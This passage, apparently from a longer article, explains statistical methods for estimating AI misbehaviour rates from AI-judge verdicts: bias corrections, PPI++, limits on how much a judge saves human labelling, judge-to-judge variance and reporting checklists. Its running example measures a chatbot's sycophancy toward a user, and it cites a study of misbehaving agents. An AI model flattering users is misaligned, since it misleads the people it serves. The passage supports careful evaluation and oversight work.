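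Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. At 95% each, the correction helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. They also estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

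The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labels come from a set with a different true rate. Suppose people labelled transcripts from the company's older model, which was sycophantic 20% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have reported 22%, which is 2 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 2 points from the new model's 6.7% and give 4.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the true rate, 2%. But the correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, and Fiedler's results show that they may not be.

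With fresh labels for each target, PPI++ was the most dependable method Fiedler tested. Even so, in the biology comparison it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another approach, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

All of these methods assume the human labels are correct. If the company's readers wrongly flag 1% of clean conversations, the methods will estimate a true rate of 2% as about 3%, and the formulas give no way to detect the error.

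### How much human labelling a judge can save

PPI++ narrowed the margin only from ±1.2 to ±1.1 points. Without the judge, the company would need about 650 human labels instead of 500 to get the same precision, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts saved it from reading about 150 transcripts.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this kind of disappointment is unavoidable in many cases. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

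1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

No unbiased method can exceed this, however many verdicts the judge gives. The paper also shows that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge is right no more often than the target, so such a judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

The theorem applies when people label a random sample and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts that are right at least half the time. In a safety test, the target is "right" when it behaves well. The café model behaves well in 98% of conversations, and the judge is right less often, in about 94.9% of them, so the limit applies. The actual multiplier is 1.29, far below 2.

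Safe models are especially hard to measure because the multiplier can exceed 2 only if the judge is wrong less often than the target misbehaves. If the judge's specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.99, it would be wrong 1.2% of the time, less often than the target misbehaves, and the multiplier would rise to about 2.35. But if the company then cut the target's sycophancy rate to 0.2%, the judge would again be wrong more often than the target misbehaves, and the multiplier could not exceed 2.

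Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2024. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below 2 for all six models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, leading models exceeded 2 only when judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge report its confidence instead of a plain yes or no helped somewhat, raising one more pairing slightly above 2, again with a target weaker than the judge.

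The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than the task. This could be true of some safety tests, because a model may flatter Dana in a way that almost any reader would notice. The company would still have to show that its judge is that accurate, and a high agreement rate isn't enough. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can agree with people on nearly every case without reducing the number of human labels needed. An example is a judge that clears every case when the behaviour is rare.

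The limit also assumes that people read a random sample. Suppose they instead read 200 flagged café conversations and 300 cleared ones, and find sycophancy in 54 of the flagged ones (27%) and none of the cleared ones. Since the judge flags 6.7% of all conversations, correctly flagged ones make up 1.8% of the total, give or take 0.4 points. Probably fewer than 1 in 100 cleared conversations are sycophantic, which could add as much as 0.9 points to the rate. The true rate is then between about 1.4% and 3.1%. That range is 1.7 points wide, compared with 2.4 for a random sample of the same size. More than half of it comes from the cleared conversations, so a company that read only flagged ones would miss the largest source of uncertainty.

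### What an error bar covers

Even after correcting for the judge's mistakes, the result could change if the company ran the test again. How much it would change depends on whether the company repeats the same scenarios, writes new ones, or uses another interrogator or judge.

The café company's original result was 36 flags in 200 conversations, or 18%. The standard formula for a percentage gives a 95% margin of ±5.3 points, but it assumes 200 unrelated conversations. The company had only fifty seed instructions and ran each one four times. If two runs of the same instruction correlate at 0.5, the 200 conversations are worth

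200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80

unrelated ones, and the margin grows to ±8.4 points. Running each instruction forty times would barely reduce it, because most of the uncertainty would come from having only fifty scenarios.

Neither margin covers the choice of judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate the sources with an equation for the variance of an average score. With *n* scenarios, *m* runs of each and *k* judges drawn from a panel of *K*, it is

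variance = *S*/*n* + *G*/(*nm*) + *E*/(*nmk*) + (*B*/*k*) × (*K* − *k*)/(*K* − 1)

*S* is the variance between scenarios, *G* the variance between runs of the same scenario, *B* the variance between judges, and *E* the remaining variance. Adding scenarios shrinks the *S*, *G* and *E* terms, but only adding judges shrinks the *B* term.

They had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and score each other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, *S* was 0.39, *G* was close to zero, *E* was 0.83 and *B* was 0.43. One run and one judge give a variance of about 0.44, and differences between judges account for 97% of it. These are the average scores out of 10 for two of the targets, with the 95% margins that a typical report would print:

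| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 ± 0.17 | 7.91 ± 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.06 ± 0.06 | 8.81 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 ± 0.13 | 8.67 ± 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.62 ± 0.12 | 9.71 ± 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.52 ± 0.13 | 8.49 ± 0.13 |

Claude's score ranges from 7.91 to 9.62, and no single margin gives any hint of this.

The 97% exaggerates the problem for anyone who only wants to compare models. A judge that is equally lenient to two models raises both scores without changing the difference between them. Comparisons suffer when judges disagree about that difference, and here they mostly agree that the two models are close, except for GPT-5.2, which put itself 0.76 points ahead of Claude. Still, three different models came first depending on which of the five was the judge.

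Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the conversations. This requires no more verdicts than using one judge throughout. With five verdicts per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotating judges. But the method uses the panel's average as its standard, so it can't remove mistakes the judges share, and judges from different companies share many.

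Adding a second judge usually gives a company much more information than having the first judge score everything again. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of the same judge. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between repeated runs. Small, older judges can be much noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score the same answers 50 times, and 45% of the variation in scores was random noise, so the difference between a single 8 and a single 9 from these judges means little.

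The judge's instructions also affect its scores, and the effect varies from judge to judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the style of prompt explained 1.2%, and particular combinations of the two explained another 5.6%. The best prompt for one judge may therefore not suit another.

The equation has no term for the interrogator. A fixed list of questions doesn't need one, but a test like Petri does, because two interrogators can get very different scores from the same target, as Slater and colleagues found. An error bar based on one interrogator may not include the other's result. The effect isn't always so large. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* reports that one of its main results kept 95% of its size when models from other families replaced the model that played the user. A company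 can find out how much the interrogator affects its scores only by trying a second one.

Published error bars often cover only variation across scenarios and runs. Those in Lynch and colleagues' study of misbehaving agents, for example, leave out mistakes by the judge that classified the outcomes. Such error bars can still be useful if readers know that they show how the result would vary with the same judge and interrogator.

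### What reporting rules would catch

Researchers have proposed several sets of rules for checking and reporting AI judges, and each catches different errors.

Norman and colleagues drew a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" from their study of 21 judges:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, next to any raw agreement figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the preference for one position.
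3. Repeat the verdicts at least three times.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the judge is highly repeatable, make sure that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The first step would reveal a judge that clears everything, and the fourth would reveal one that predicts preferences but can't identify a correct answer, as Llama 3.3 70B did. The second step would still pass a judge like MiniMax M2.7, whose changes of verdict largely cancelled out, so the company should also report how often the verdict changes with the order.

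The protocol also checks the judge on public benchmarks rather than on the target's own transcripts, so it can't show whether the judge's specificity differs between models, for example 0.98 for model A and 0.95 for model B.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach, with five cards containing 45 questions about the purpose of the test, the criteria, the judge's set-up, the trial phase and the final results. One question is about what the criteria miss, and answering it would have shown that the café rubric left out excessive praise. Others cover the judge's exact version and the date of use, so that a later reader can tell whether a change in scores coincided with a change of judge.

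Researchers filling in the cards also report which models, prompts and settings they tried beforehand, and the results. Their answers would show whether a company tried five judging set-ups and published the lowest rate. But the cards are mostly a record of what the company did and don't set a standard for the answers. A company could fill in all 45 and still publish 6.7% for a model whose true rate is 2%.

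In a seven-point checklist that deals with that error, Fiedler asks the company to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with confidence intervals, and the difference in *J* between any two targets. The company must also state whether it corrected the rate, how many human labels it used and what its error bars cover. If *J* is low or differs between targets, Fiedler wants the company to weaken its claim instead of looking for a method that gives a more favourable number.

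| Error | Norman and colleagues' protocol | LLJ Cards | Fiedler's checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement only because the behaviour is rare | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Preference for one position | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A rubric that leaves out part of the behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| Choosing the set-up with the best result | No | Yes | No |
| Different error rates for different targets | No | Possibly | Yes |
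| Error bars that leave out the judge | No | Possibly | Yes |
| A result that depends on the interrogator | No | No | No |

"Possibly" means that a card includes a general question, such as whether the researchers tested the judge's validity, and that a careful answer to it would mention the problem.

None of the three requires a second interrogator, because all of them are about judges, but a test with a simulated user needs one. The company could repeat a random sample of its scenarios with another interrogator, have people label some transcripts from each, and publish both corrected rates. If the rates were 2% and 9%, publishing only the average of 5.5% with a narrow error bar would hide the most important result, which is how much the rate depends on the interrogator.
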